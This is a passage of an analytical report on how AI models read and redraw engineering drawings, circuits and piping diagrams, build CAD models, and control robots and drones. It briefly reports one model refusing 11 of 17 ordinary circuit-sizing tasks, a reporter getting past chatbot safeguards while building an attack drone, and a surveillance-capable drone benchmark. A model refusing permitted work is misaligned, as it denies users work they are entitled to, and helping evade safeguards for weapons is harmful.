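Models that read drawings well don't always redraw them well. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-5.6 Sol but rebuilt pages much better. Rebuilding a page requires reproducing every line and label, while answering a question may require only one fact. DeepSeek also took about twelve times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have helped, though Qwen3.8-27B took even more and did badly.

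A model can draw a shape accurately but put it on the wrong layer of the file. About 63% of the points that Astra placed correctly were also on the correct layer, compared with 86% for GLM-5.3-Flash, which drew less accurately. In one detail of a bridge pier, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both had a geometry F1 of 100 but layer-aware scores of 12 and 11.

Zheng and colleagues consider the layer test fair because the print shows line thickness and dashes, and a drafter can infer a line's layer from what it depicts. But they report no score for human drafters. Two models that redraw a detail perfectly but put nearly all of it on the "wrong" layers may have followed a consistent scheme that differs from the designer's, and the file could still be easy to edit. Other mistakes are clearer, such as when one agent put a centre line on the layer for symbols even though there was a layer for centre lines.

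Rebuilding a whole set at once lowered Astra's page score by only 3.4 points, to 87.8, while most of the other models lost more than 20. Astra took far fewer steps per page when rebuilding a set, averaging 42 steps for about eight pages, compared with 22 for a single page. One page's score fell from 98.2 when rebuilt alone to 76.7 when rebuilt as part of a 13-page set. Its lines were still accurate, but Astra kept only 26 of 69 dimensions as proper dimension objects and drew the rest as loose lines. Some labels were cut off or missing.

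Even so, Astra's rebuilt pages kept most of the printed information. Astra scored 93.4% on the same 122 questions when it worked from its own file instead of the print. The score doesn't measure the layers, because the questions don't depend on them.

### A page score that is higher than its parts allow

Astra's page score of 91.2 doesn't match the measures behind it. Even if every object were on one of the nine layers, the published weights would give

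0.25 × 95.5 + 0.30 × 59.9 + 0.10 × 100 + 0.20 × 91.7 + 0.15 × 94.6 = 84.4

GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also have page scores above the maximum that this formula allows, by about 3 to 7 points.

The appendix gives a possible reason. Each design office names its layers differently, and the researchers wrote rules to translate those names into the nine standard ones. Where the rules don't cover a page, the program leaves out the layer measures and averages the rest. Without the layer measures, Astra's average would be 94.0. An overall score of 91.2 would require about 70% of the pages to have no layer score.

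The test with damaged files suggests the share was smaller. A page with no layer score loses no points when its layers are scrambled, and a page with one loses at most about 40. The average loss was 19 points, so at least about 47% of the pages had a layer score. If exactly 47% did, Astra's page score would be about 89, still two points short.

This estimate assumes that pages with and without a layer score were otherwise similar. Differences between them could account for the rest, but the paper doesn't report how many pages had no layer score. The separate measures are therefore a better guide to what Astra can do than the page score.

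### Designing a changed sheet

Each of the 19 design tasks has a known answer because it is based on a real sheet that the designer adapted from another in the same set. In one task, the slab widens from 325 to 350 cm, and the model has to update the number of bars, their lengths and the tables of materials. Zheng and colleagues selected tasks in which every changed value follows from the new parameters or the supplied pages.

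They measured the share of changed values that each model wrote correctly, and also gave each sheet a page score:

| Model | Correct | Left at the old value | Wrong or missing | Page score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48% | 18% | 34% | 58.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49% | 19% | 32% | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40% | 34% | 26% | 65.1 |

Submitting the old sheet unchanged would have earned a page score of 64.1, 6.0 points more than Astra's designs earned. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest page score of the three mainly because it changed less. The share of correct new values is the better measure, because a builder can't use a sheet that still shows the old bridge.

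Astra usually recognised that a value had to change but often calculated the new one incorrectly. One task was to redesign an abutment cap, the concrete beam on top of the support at the end of a bridge. The instructions were to lengthen reinforcement bar 3A from 3,430 to 5,042 mm. In the designer's version, the cap becomes wider and skewed, so its corners are no longer right angles.

Astra got bars 1, 2 and 3A right but kept the cap rectangular. It gave the length of bar 3 as 7,902 mm, while the designer had 8,712 mm, and left bar 4 unchanged. The totals depend on all of the bars:

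total steel weight = sum of (number of bars × length × weight per metre)

Bar 3 was 810 mm too short. If the cap had 20 of these bars, the order would be 16.2 m short for that bar alone. Every total on Astra's sheet was wrong, although most of the bars in the example were right.

Errors compound here much as they do in a long procedure, so the 48% doesn't mean that Astra made a separate mistake in about half of its calculations. However, a correct number can be anywhere on the page, so a length written next to the wrong bar could count as correct.

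The program compares the sheet with the designer's file but doesn't check the structure's strength or whether it complies with building codes, so a high score doesn't show that the structure is safe. The prints are also clean copies from the original files, whereas the record drawings of an old bridge may be faded scans with handwritten changes.

### When a 3D model looks right but doesn't work

A parametric 3D model can store the relationships that a printed sheet loses. When an engineer changes one dimension, the software updates everything that depends on it, but only if whoever built the model set up the right relationships.

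In October 2026, Zou, Shen and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to make editable computer-aided design (CAD) versions of 11 existing shapes (*Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2026). All 11 outputs opened as parametric models, but only six consisted of valid solids. The researchers changed ten dimensions in each of those six, one at a time, and 52 of the 60 changes worked. Only four of the original 11 models were valid and passed all ten changes. In one failure, making a housing deeper filled in the openings of its holes.

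Astra also had trouble making parts that fit together. It rebuilt eight designs from engineering drawings, and in six of them every part was a valid solid. Of the three designs with several parts, one could be assembled, one had overlapping parts, and one couldn't be fully assembled because of missing structures and wrong dimensions. An engineer might not notice such faults until assembly, because each part may look acceptable on its own.

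With four successes in only 11 cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 65%. But the cases came from engineering practice, and Astra ran at its highest reasoning setting, with tools and time to revise its work. Its revisions corrected some errors and sometimes introduced new ones. Rebuilding a design from drawings took between 25 and 68 minutes, and the slowest task in the study, which started from rendered images, took 3 hours and 41 minutes.

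*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested eight older models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 300 parts. Each model had one attempt per part to write a program that builds it. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, but 58.1% of those solids failed at least one engineering requirement, such as a specified dimension or a minimum wall thickness.

Some faults appeared only when the researchers changed a dimension and simulated the part under load. One program wrongly tied the base of a cone and the circle of bolt holes to the radius of a flange (the flat rim used to bolt a part down). At the smallest radius, the stress was 3.43 megapascals, about three times the correct part's 1.15 megapascals. The simulation ran without errors at every setting, so checking only that it ran would have missed the problem.

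The models did better at editing existing parts, with success rates of 59% to 72%, but success depended on how the part was built. For one group of parts, 247 of 248 edits that added a single independent body succeeded. When the construction involved joins, cuts or several bodies, the success rate was 40% to 46%. As with the abutment cap, the difficulty was updating everything else the change affected.

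Newer models still have these difficulties. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) tested 13 combinations of models and agent software, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 100 tasks. All 13 scored zero on five of the tasks that required creating a part and then editing it. *EngiWorld* (2026) tested seven models on 26 professional engineering programs. The best model scored 44.7 out of 100, and only 3.6% of attempts succeeded when a task required coordinating work across several programs.

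## Tracing connections in circuit and process diagrams

Circuit schematics and piping diagrams mainly show which parts are connected, whereas a bridge drawing gives the parts' sizes and positions. Moving a resistor across the page doesn't change the circuit, as long as its two ends still meet the same wires. Mathematically, schematics and piping diagrams are graphs, meaning sets of objects with links between them. Models usually find the objects but often get some of the links wrong. In the newest test of general models on schematic images, the best model got the whole circuit right 56% of the time.

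### One misread crossing

Suppose a 9-volt source, V1, feeds two resistors in series, R1 (1,000 ohms) and R2 (2,000 ohms). A third wire runs from the point between the resistors to an output at the top of the page, crossing the wire from V1 to R1. The crossing has no dot, which by convention means the two wires aren't connected.

Each line of a netlist gives a component, the nodes it connects to and its value. A node is a set of wires that are all joined. As Ma, Wang and colleagues explain in *NetlistBench* (2026), a netlist has no explicit links between components, and two terminals are connected simply because they share a node name. Here are the correct netlist and the one a model would write if it took the crossing for a junction:

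| Correct | Crossing misread |
|---|---|
| V1 in 0 9 | V1 in 0 9 |
| R1 in out 1k | R1 in in 1k |
| R2 out 0 2k | R2 in 0 2k |

Ten of the twelve entries are still correct. But both ends of R1 are now on the same node, so no current flows through it and the output rises from 6 volts (9 × 2,000 / 3,000) to 9 volts, which could destroy a part rated for 6.

The correct circuit has three connections: V1 to R1, R1 to R2, and R2 back to V1. The misread circuit puts four terminals on the node "in", which makes six connected pairs, and has a seventh pair at node 0. Three of the seven pairs are correct, so precision is 43%, recall is 100% and F1, which gives partial credit, is 60%. Exact match is zero. If we instead count terminals on the right node, four of the six are correct and F1 is 67%. F1 scores from papers that count connections differently are therefore hard to compare.

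Testers compare two netlists by checking for graph isomorphism, which means that the components and nodes of one can be paired with those of the other so that every connection matches. They don't compare the text, because a model that writes "n1" for "out" has described the same circuit. The isomorphism check can miss errors in component values. *SINA* (Aldowaish, Karumanchi and colleagues, 2026) shows a netlist with two resistors swapped, which had the right connections but behaved differently in simulation. In the example above, swapping R1 and R2 would give an output of 3 volts.

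### Reading schematic images

Older models made basic mistakes even on small circuits. In *Towards Reliable AI-Assisted Analog Design*, Kochar, Lee and Chandrakasan (2026) gave GPT-4o a picture of a comparator, a circuit that detects which of two voltages is higher. The comparator had seven PMOS transistors, which switch on when the voltage at their gate is low, and four NMOS transistors, which switch on when it is high. GPT-4o's best attempt had the correct total of 11 transistors, but three were PMOS and eight were NMOS. It also connected the two inputs to the transistors' drains, which carry the current, instead of their gates, which control it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the example is mainly of historical interest.

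*SGAnalog* (Li and Ding, 2026) tested much newer models in October 2026, using 66 schematics from Tiny Tapeout, a scheme through which people get their small chip designs manufactured. Each image and its reference netlist came from the same design file, so nobody had to transcribe the answer key by hand. The table's last column is calculated from the other two, using the fact that every exact netlist has an F1 of 100%.

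| Model | Exact netlists | Average F1 | Average F1 when not exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.1% | 85.3% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.5% | 71.1% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.4% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% | 76.7% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.7% | 60.4% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 13.6% | 51.2% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 30.7% | 30% |

Claude Opus 5 got six more circuits exactly right than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its failures were much worse. Opus 5 would be better for putting a netlist straight into a simulator, but an engineer who plans to check and repair the netlist might prefer GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only three circuits. The test included no GPT-6 model.

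Most models did much worse on circuits with 15 to 49 transistors than on those with 5 to 14. Li and Ding conclude that the models struggle with tracing the wiring rather than reading the print, because models that got the connections right also copied at least 92% of the transistor sizes correctly. But the scoring uses the correct wiring to match transistors, so this figure apparently covers only the circuits that a model got right, and the models may have misread more of the print on the others. Claude Haiku 4.5's perfect score for sizes comes from a single circuit.

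Labels seem to help with tracing. When Li and Ding removed designers' names for wires and components, the number of circuits Opus 5 matched exactly fell from 34 to 24, even though the scoring ignores names. Labels may give the model fixed points to return to while it follows a line. Designers also often connect two distant wires only by giving them the same label. If any of these drawings did this, removing the labels also removed the information that those wires were connected.

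The labels could also have helped Opus 5 recognize designs from its training data, since all of the circuits are public. Claude Fable 5 was right on 62% of the circuits from before its training cutoff and on only 4 of the 13 newer ones. But the newer circuits may be harder, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which have earlier cutoffs, did about as well on circuits from after their cutoffs as on earlier ones.

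Models that read circuits well did not necessarily design them well. In a second test, the models received 17 circuits with the transistor sizes removed and had to choose new sizes, which a simulator compared with the designer's. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 91 points out of 100. Claude Fable 5 scored 32, mostly because it refused 11 of the tasks, although it had transcribed the same circuits.

### A specialised program for tracing wires

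SINA, a system built by Aldowaish and colleagues, traces connections with ordinary software. A trained detector finds the components and blanks them out, leaving only the wires. The software then treats each group of touching pixels as one node. SINA uses GPT-4o mainly to match the printed names and values to the components.

This method would turn every crossing into a junction, because crossing wires touch in the drawing. SINA therefore looks for crossings first and processes the drawing twice for each one, with a different wire cut each time. It found 87% of the crossings in a test set and reported none that didn't exist. If its misses are independent, it would find all the crossings in a drawing with five about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 50%).

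SINA got the connections right in 37 of 40 schematics. But Aldowaish and colleagues chose drawings without crossings, because the older system they were comparing it with couldn't handle them, so the result can't show that specialised software beats a general model on drawings like Li and Ding's. Of the 40 netlists, 39 ran in a simulator without errors, including at least two with wrong connections, which an engineer would have missed by checking only that the simulation worked.

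### Circuits supplied as text

A model that gets a schematic wrong may have failed to see the lines or failed to reason about how the circuit fits together. NetlistBench, which appeared in August 2026, tests the second ability alone by supplying circuits as netlists. It has 2,342 cases in 24 types of task. The table shows the share of cases that three models got right with reasoning switched off, and that DeepSeek-V4-Flash got right with reasoning on:

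| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a component's values | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| List the nodes of one component | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Find everything attached to a node | 98% | 42% | 53% | 96% |
| Find what is connected to one terminal | 97% | 13% | 12% | 93% |
| Judge whether two netlists are the same circuit | 90% | 67% | 49% | 97% |
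| Remove a component | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Add a component | 83% | 72% | 41% | 55% |
| Make 3 linked edits | 80% | 71% | 44% | 74% |
| Make 15 linked edits | 26% | 34% | 0% | 31% |
| All 24 types | 82% | 71% | 55% | 81% |

The easy tasks need only one line of the netlist. In the example with two resistors, the line for R1 shows that it connects to "in" and "out". To find what else connects to "out", a model has to search the other lines for the same name, and GPT-4.1 usually failed at this. The netlist gave all the information in plain text, so difficulty reading images can't explain the failures.

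Reasoning mostly fixed these searches but didn't make long series of edits reliable. If errors are independent, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 edits all correspond to getting 91% to 94% of single edits right. The simple formula for compounding errors therefore works fairly well here, though it fits many long procedures badly. Ma and colleagues found that wrong netlists often looked plausible but were missing an edit or included a change to a connection that should have stayed the same. They recommend checking the structure after every edit.

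Comparing these results with Li and Ding's suggests that much of the difficulty comes from reading the picture. A fairly small model with reasoning answered over 90% of questions about connections from text, while the best model missed part of the circuit in 44% of images. The comparison is loose because the two tests share no models, and a whole netlist has many more chances for error than a single question. If a model got each of 20 connections right 97% of the time, it would get all 20 right in only 54% of circuits.

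### Drawing a schematic from a description

Researchers have also tested models on the reverse task, drawing a circuit from a description. *MultModLM* (Kulkarni and Pudukotai Dinkarrao, 2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 draw schematics of 99 digital designs written in a hardware description language. Each model then rated the other's drawings against eight yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the data flow was correct. Gemini 3's drawings met 31% of the criteria and GPT-5.2's met 30%.

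Those scores are unreliable, because the models' ratings matched a human's hardly more often than chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.013 for one model and 0.000 for the other. A kappa of exactly zero can occur when one rater gives the same verdict every time, and in the example that Kulkarni and Pudukotai Dinkarrao print, the human failed the drawing on all eight criteria. If that was typical, the models' ratings were far too high. The model judges in LED-BENCH agreed with a human far more closely, but they only had to compare two written answers.

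Software can check the connections in a drawing if it can read the drawing's file. *Weave* (2026) describes a conventional program that draws a schematic from a netlist, converts the drawing back into a netlist and accepts the drawing only if every connection matches the original. Otherwise, it tries a simpler layout.

### Inferring pipes from equipment labels

In a piping diagram, the objects are tanks, pumps, valves and instruments, and the links are pipes and control signals. *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs*, a paper for a conference in June 2026 whose two-step method appeared earlier in connection with shortcuts, reports results for two drawings. One shows a plant that makes nitrogen, with 38 labelled items and 53 connections, and the other shows a plant that cleans flue gas, with 73 items and 101 connections. Gemini 3 Pro did every step, and the figures are averages over ten runs:

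| Method | Nitrogen: items | Nitrogen: connections | Flue gas: items | Flue gas: connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, from the image | 86% | 56% | 78% | 59% |
| One step, with a summary of the process | 87% | 60% | 78% | 67% |
| Two steps, without design rules | 100% | 50% | 100% | 38% |
| Two steps, with the summary and design rules | 100% | 81% | 100% | 74% |

When the model only had to list the labels, it found nearly all of them. The second step works without the drawing, but as long as it had the design rules, it got more connections right than the model that looked at the drawing.

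The researchers credit both the rules and the division into two steps. But dividing the task without the rules made the connections worse. Giving the rules to the model that saw the drawing could well have worked best, but they never tested this.

The rules also explain how equipment labels can encode where a stream goes and the order of the units. Both drawings used consistent labels, which may have revealed many of the connections. The method would probably do worse on an old plant where several contractors had each used their own labeling system.

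Even the best version's result for the flue-gas plant would have needed an average of 48 changes to match the true diagram. About 26 of these were for connections that the model failed to get right, and most of the other 22 were probably for connections that it invented. An invented connection could be worse than a missing one if an operator relied on it. The paper does not report costs.

### Image, design file or graph

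Some plants have "smart" piping diagrams, which store the equipment and its connections as data behind the picture. Alimin and Schweidtmann (2026), in *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams*, used one to compare different ways of supplying the same drawing. Their system, ChatP&ID, converts the design file into a graph that a model can query. They asked 19 questions, such as which valves to close to isolate a tank from everything upstream, and ran each one twice. The tests took place in September 2025. These are the results for GPT-5:

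| What GPT-5 received | Input tokens | Score (0 to 1) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | not given | 0.76 | $0.010 |
| Original design file | 150,000 | 0.89 | $0.175 |
| Full graph | 66,000 | 0.90 | $0.113 |
| Graph with simplified piping | 32,000 | 0.93 | $0.055 |
| Graph with piping, instruments and equipment simplified | 7,000 | 0.94 | $0.027 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from replacing the picture with data. Simplifying the data by removing internal codes and merging the many small segments of a pipe into one link then raised the score a little and cut the cost by 85%. This loses a few details, and the full graph was slightly better for looking up single facts (0.95 compared with 0.91).

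Scores with the image were lowest on questions that required following pipes (0.67, compared with 0.92 for the simplest graph) and on listing several components with their specifications (0.61, compared with 1.00). The gap was much smaller when GPT-5 had to describe the whole process (0.93, compared with 1.00).

A cheaper model given a graph can outperform a more expensive one given an image. GPT-5-mini scored 0.91 with the simplest graph, at $0.004 per question, while GPT-5 scored 0.76 with the image, at $0.010. GPT-5-mini also did better with the whole graph than with tools to fetch the relevant part, where it scored between 0.82 and 0.86 overall. Such tools may be more useful for a real plant, because the cost of supplying the whole graph grows with every page.

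These scores are averages of the marks GPT-5-mini gave each answer for relatedness, completeness, correctness and coherence, not the share of correct answers. Claude Haiku 3.5 gave the wrong pressure for a safety valve and still got 0.6 for relatedness. GPT-5-mini also marked its own answers, and with the image it scored 0.83, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5. That gap could be chance, since there were only 19 questions about one simple drawing, but GPT-5-mini may also have favoured its own answers.

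Newer models may read the image more accurately. Alimin and Schweidtmann suspect that some errors arose because the service shrank the image, which was 5,485 by 3,186 pixels. GPT-6 Astra can take an image of that size without shrinking it, as about 17,200 patches. At one token per patch, however, the image would need more than twice as many tokens as the simplest graph, so it would no longer be the option that uses the fewest tokens.

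If a diagram has a machine-readable file, giving the model a trimmed version of that file is probably better than giving it a picture. But most industrial piping diagrams exist only as PDFs or on paper, and a graph made from a picture contains any errors introduced by the conversion. The two-step method's accuracy is 74% to 81% per connection, so if errors were independent, a route through five connections would be complete only 22% to 34% of the time. Someone would have to check the graph against the drawing before using it to decide which valves to close.

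## Operating an unfamiliar robot or drone

Someone who wants to program an unfamiliar robot often has to work from scattered online information, some of it wrong, instead of a single manual. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much Claude could help people do this with a robot dog. Ten months later, a newer Claude model did most of the same work by itself in about ten minutes. Neither the model nor the people managed to program the robot to fetch a ball without someone steering it.

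### A day with a robot dog

In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers and engineers spent a day trying to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. None had much experience with robots. Anthropic split them at random into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. The other team relied on the internet and its own ideas.

The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to it, get data from its video camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program for steering it to the ball and back. Finally, they had to write a program that would let the robot find and fetch the ball on its own.

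The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. By the end of the day, its robot could find the ball, walk to it and move it around, but couldn't bring it back.

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There are several ways to connect, and the information online varies in accuracy. The team without Claude believed some of the wrong claims, gave up on the easiest method too early and still had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, and without it the gap between the teams might have been larger. One member of that team then kept working on the lidar and got usable data only near the end of the day.

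The team without Claude was faster at two tasks. Once it had a video connection, it wrote its steering program faster, though the program showed the operator only occasional still images, while the other team's showed live video. It also worked out how to track the robot's position faster. The team with Claude had almost solved that problem in the same time, but its coordinates were flipped. It switched to a different approach, which failed, before returning to fix the bug.

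Having Claude write code made it easy to try many things at once and to get distracted. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code as the team without it, some of it for side projects such as steering the robot with typed English commands. People on both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better in a quiz about the software they had used.

Claude's help didn't prevent simple mistakes either. The team once told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off.

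### The same tasks without people

The first experiment used Claude Opus 4.1. Before the teams started, the company checked whether the model could do the tasks alone, and it got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026), a follow-up with the same title, describes an attempt by Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, approved the model's commands and let the model move on to each new task.

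Ilie and colleagues left out the parts in which a person had to hold a controller or steer the robot. The table compares the remaining tasks, with Opus 4.7's times averaged over three trials:

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| The same four and one more | not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
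| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

The extra task was apparently detecting the ball. It took the team with Claude 83 minutes and Opus 4.7 about two and a half.

Opus 4.7 quickly found the best way to connect, and much of its code worked the first time. But it also chose an outdated object-detection program and had to work around that. Ilie and colleagues think this is why one of the three detection trials took much longer than the others.

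The model still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and in position to knock it back, but controlled the pushes poorly. Fetching needs closed-loop control, which means watching the result of each movement and correcting the next one. If the ball has to roll five metres and the push is 10° off, it ends up nearly 90 cm to one side unless the robot corrects its path. A person with a controller can see the ball drifting and nudge it back, but a program has to detect the drift, work out how the last push caused it and adjust before the ball has gone too far.

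A colleague with more robotics experience programmed the robot to fetch, so the robot itself was capable of it. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could very likely do the same with more time and better supporting software, but they hadn't shown this.

### What the comparison supports

Anthropic assigned eight people at random, but there was only one team in each condition. Even if Claude had made no difference, the team with Claude would have been faster half the time. A twofold gap is harder to attribute to luck, but without more teams we can't tell how much such groups normally vary. One bad decision, such as giving up on the easiest connection, could account for much of the gap.

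In the first phase, a chance difference in equipment could easily be mistaken for an effect of Claude. The team with Claude was faster in this phase too, even though it didn't use Claude. It happened to get the robot's standalone controller, while the other team had to download an app to a phone.

The choice of participants probably widened the gap. They all used Claude every day, so the team without it had to work without a tool they were used to. That team expressed confusion twice as often, and every member said it felt strange to work that way. Anthropic expects a smaller difference among people less familiar with AI, since those with a model would need time to get used to it and those without one wouldn't miss it.

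The result for Opus 4.7 is much harder to attribute to chance. The model was at least ten times faster on every task that a team had completed, and its times varied little between trials. This is good evidence that it could start with an unconnected robot and produce working control software almost unaided. It is weaker evidence about how much models had improved, because the test used a newer model and also removed the people working with it. A team of four with Opus 4.7 might have been nearly as fast as the model alone, or might have slowed it down.

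The researcher's role was small, but someone who approves commands can also stop a bad one, and Ilie and colleagues don't report whether that happened. The tasks also suited a language model, because they mostly required software that passed data and commands between a laptop and a finished product, and none required the model to work out how the robot should move its legs.

### How much the documentation mattered

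Project Fetch provides little evidence about whether Claude can use a technical document, because the model could also draw on its training, searches, and trial and error. The experiment did not vary the documentation to measure its effect.

The clearest effect of documentation was harmful, because wrong claims online delayed the team without Claude by several hours. Claude may have avoided this problem by spotting the error when comparing sources, by remembering the right method from training, or by trying several methods quickly. Anthropic mentions that the team with Claude explored the methods more efficiently, which fits the last explanation but doesn't exclude the others. Which explanation is right would matter for a robot released after the model's training, because the model would have no method to remember.

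Opus 4.7 chose an outdated detection program, which suggests that it relied partly on memory. A model that had read current documentation would probably have found a newer program, while one working from memory might well choose whatever was common in its training data.

Many robotics tasks may not need a document. One task in *drone bench*, a small separate benchmark, is to write code that estimates a drone's position, speed and orientation from its sensors. According to the project's logs, models from the "4.5" generation knew most of the relevant concepts but often made one or two crucial mistakes that they failed to find. The "4.6" models did clearly better. The methods needed are common in training data, so a good score shows that a model can apply what it already knows.

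### A repeatable test with drones

Project Fetch required a warehouse, a robot and a day of eight people's time, so it's hard to repeat with every new model. Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, built a benchmark called Drone-Bench that runs mostly in simulation. Models write code that lets a commercial drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. This ability is dual-use, since it could help with search and rescue or unlawful surveillance.

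Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes the results from July 2026. Anthropic advised on the benchmark, but Andon Labs ran the tests and didn't give Anthropic access to the benchmark. It has five parts: mapping the office, locating the drone on the map, flying between rooms, recognising the person and following them. For each part, people at Andon Labs worked with coding agents to produce a reference solution, and a model passes if it does at least as well. The baseline therefore represents AI experts who have modern AI tools but aren't full-time roboticists, and a specialist team might do much better.

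Andon Labs tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, starting with GPT-4o. Newer models generally got further on every part. Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching the baseline on every part except mapping, where it got about 47% of the way.

That result counts the best of ten runs. Averaged over its runs, Fable 5 reached the baseline on only three of the five parts. The best of ten can make an unreliable model look good. If a model has a 10% chance of passing on each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of passing at least once in ten is

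1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

By Anthropic's estimate, what models can do consistently is about six months behind what they can do at their best.

Fable 5 also controlled the real drone. It detected and followed the person noticeably better than the reference solution, but it couldn't fly from room to room. Errors in its map caused errors in locating the drone and planning a route, and the model flew the drone into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. Someone who tested only the complete mission would have recorded a failure without learning that most of the parts already worked.

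GPT-6 Astra supplied the missing part within about two months. According to *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026), it was the first model to pass the benchmark, and it beat the human-AI baseline on all five parts. *危險無人機？*, on the Chinese-language news site 世界新聞網, cites the San Francisco outlet SFGATE and reports a weaker result, with Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scoring above 90%, almost as well as human-written code. The accounts may differ because one gives the best run and the other an average.

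A pass applies only to a narrow set of conditions. The drones flew slowly around a single office floor with few people, and Andon Labs didn't test them outdoors or in large crowds.

Drone-Bench doesn't measure document use either, and a good score wouldn't imply it, because a model can get the information it needs in other ways. In one run, Fable 5 needed to know how far the drone's camera was tilted. A data sheet might have given the angle, but the model estimated it to within four degrees from simulated video.

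### When the model controls each movement

In both projects, the model wrote a program and the program moved the robot. Newer models can also control a robot more directly. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can specify the exact positions a robot's gripper should move to. Astra was briefly the top-rated model on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built specially for robotics.

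Speed is still a serious limit, because Astra pauses for seconds before a movement. The pauses didn't prevent it from painting a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm on its fifth attempt, because the canvas doesn't move. But a ball rolling at half a metre per second would travel 1.5 metres during a three-second pause. The researchers Williams interviewed also pointed out that Astra reacts poorly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on the robot itself.

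Some of the delay comes from the software between the model and the robot. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically needed 16.6 minutes. With controls that let it adjust the speed and send several commands without waiting for another AI response, it succeeded in all 10 and typically needed 4 minutes. If the controls made no difference to success, a gap this large in success rates would occur about 3% of the time. The choice of agent loop had a similarly large effect on performance on some written procedures.

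Gripping objects remains difficult even for the newest models. In a benchmark from November 2026, nine models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. All nine got full marks for navigating a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine, and they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, fully succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts. The models had five practice runs for each task and could save instructions for later, so they were partly working from a manual they had written themselves.

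### From helping people to working alone

Ilie and colleagues see Project Fetch as part of a wider pattern in which models first help people with a task, then people help the models, and finally the models do it largely alone. They say the same happened earlier in cybersecurity. In *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025), an AI model wrote a drone's control software with a person prompting it, which fits the middle stage.

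A plausible reason for the pattern is that when a model already supplies most of the knowledge, the person may be left with tasks like running commands and copying error messages back, which an agent with the right tools can do itself. Connecting to the robot dog fits this explanation well. In August 2025 Claude could help a team connect but could not do it alone, and by June 2026 it needed someone only to plug in the cable and approve commands.

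The reason applies less well when people contribute manual work or quick reactions. After some practice, people could steer the robot dog to nudge the ball back, while Opus 4.7 failed at the autonomous version. The choice of tasks also makes rapid progress more likely to show up. Anthropic wanted a task that Claude couldn't yet do alone but that people could get much of the way through in a day, so it was probably close to what the next models could do.

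If the pattern holds, studies of uplift will become harder to interpret, because a person may interrupt a capable model or overrule its good suggestions and do worse than the model would alone. The study would then understate what the model can do. Anthropic also expects pressure to treat human oversight as a burden once models reliably match teams of people and AI. Human oversight in the first experiment included the organiser who caught the runaway robot.

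### When the hardware isn't ready-made

The robot dog and the office drone were finished products. Matt Smith, a reporter, had a much harder time building a machine from parts. Mother Jones' *AI helped me build a killer drone* (2026) says that he had no engineering background and spent eleven months trying to make a prototype of an autonomous attack drone to find out whether chatbots' safeguards would stop him.

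The safeguards stopped Smith only briefly, but he nearly failed at the physical work. In *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), he writes that he made most of his progress on the software in a single day, while assembly took months. Wiring schematics were missing or wrong, he had to hire several people with relevant experience, and the drone tipped over and damaged itself on early attempts. It eventually flew a preset route on its own and returned to within a few feet of its starting point, but then crashed because it had not handled altitude properly.

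This one case can't show how much the chatbots helped, because nobody with similar skills tried the same project without them, and some of his help came from people he hired. The single autonomous flight tested only the preset route, so his claims about the rest of the software are largely untested.

When code fails, it often produces an error message that a model can read. Smith's example of a physical failure was one wire out of a dozen that he had put in the wrong place, which the chatbot didn't guess. It depended on him to report the problem, and he didn't know there was one. A photograph might have helped, but the chatbot would then have had to match a schematic, if a correct one existed, to a real bundle of wires.

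## How dual-use laboratory capability is tested on paper

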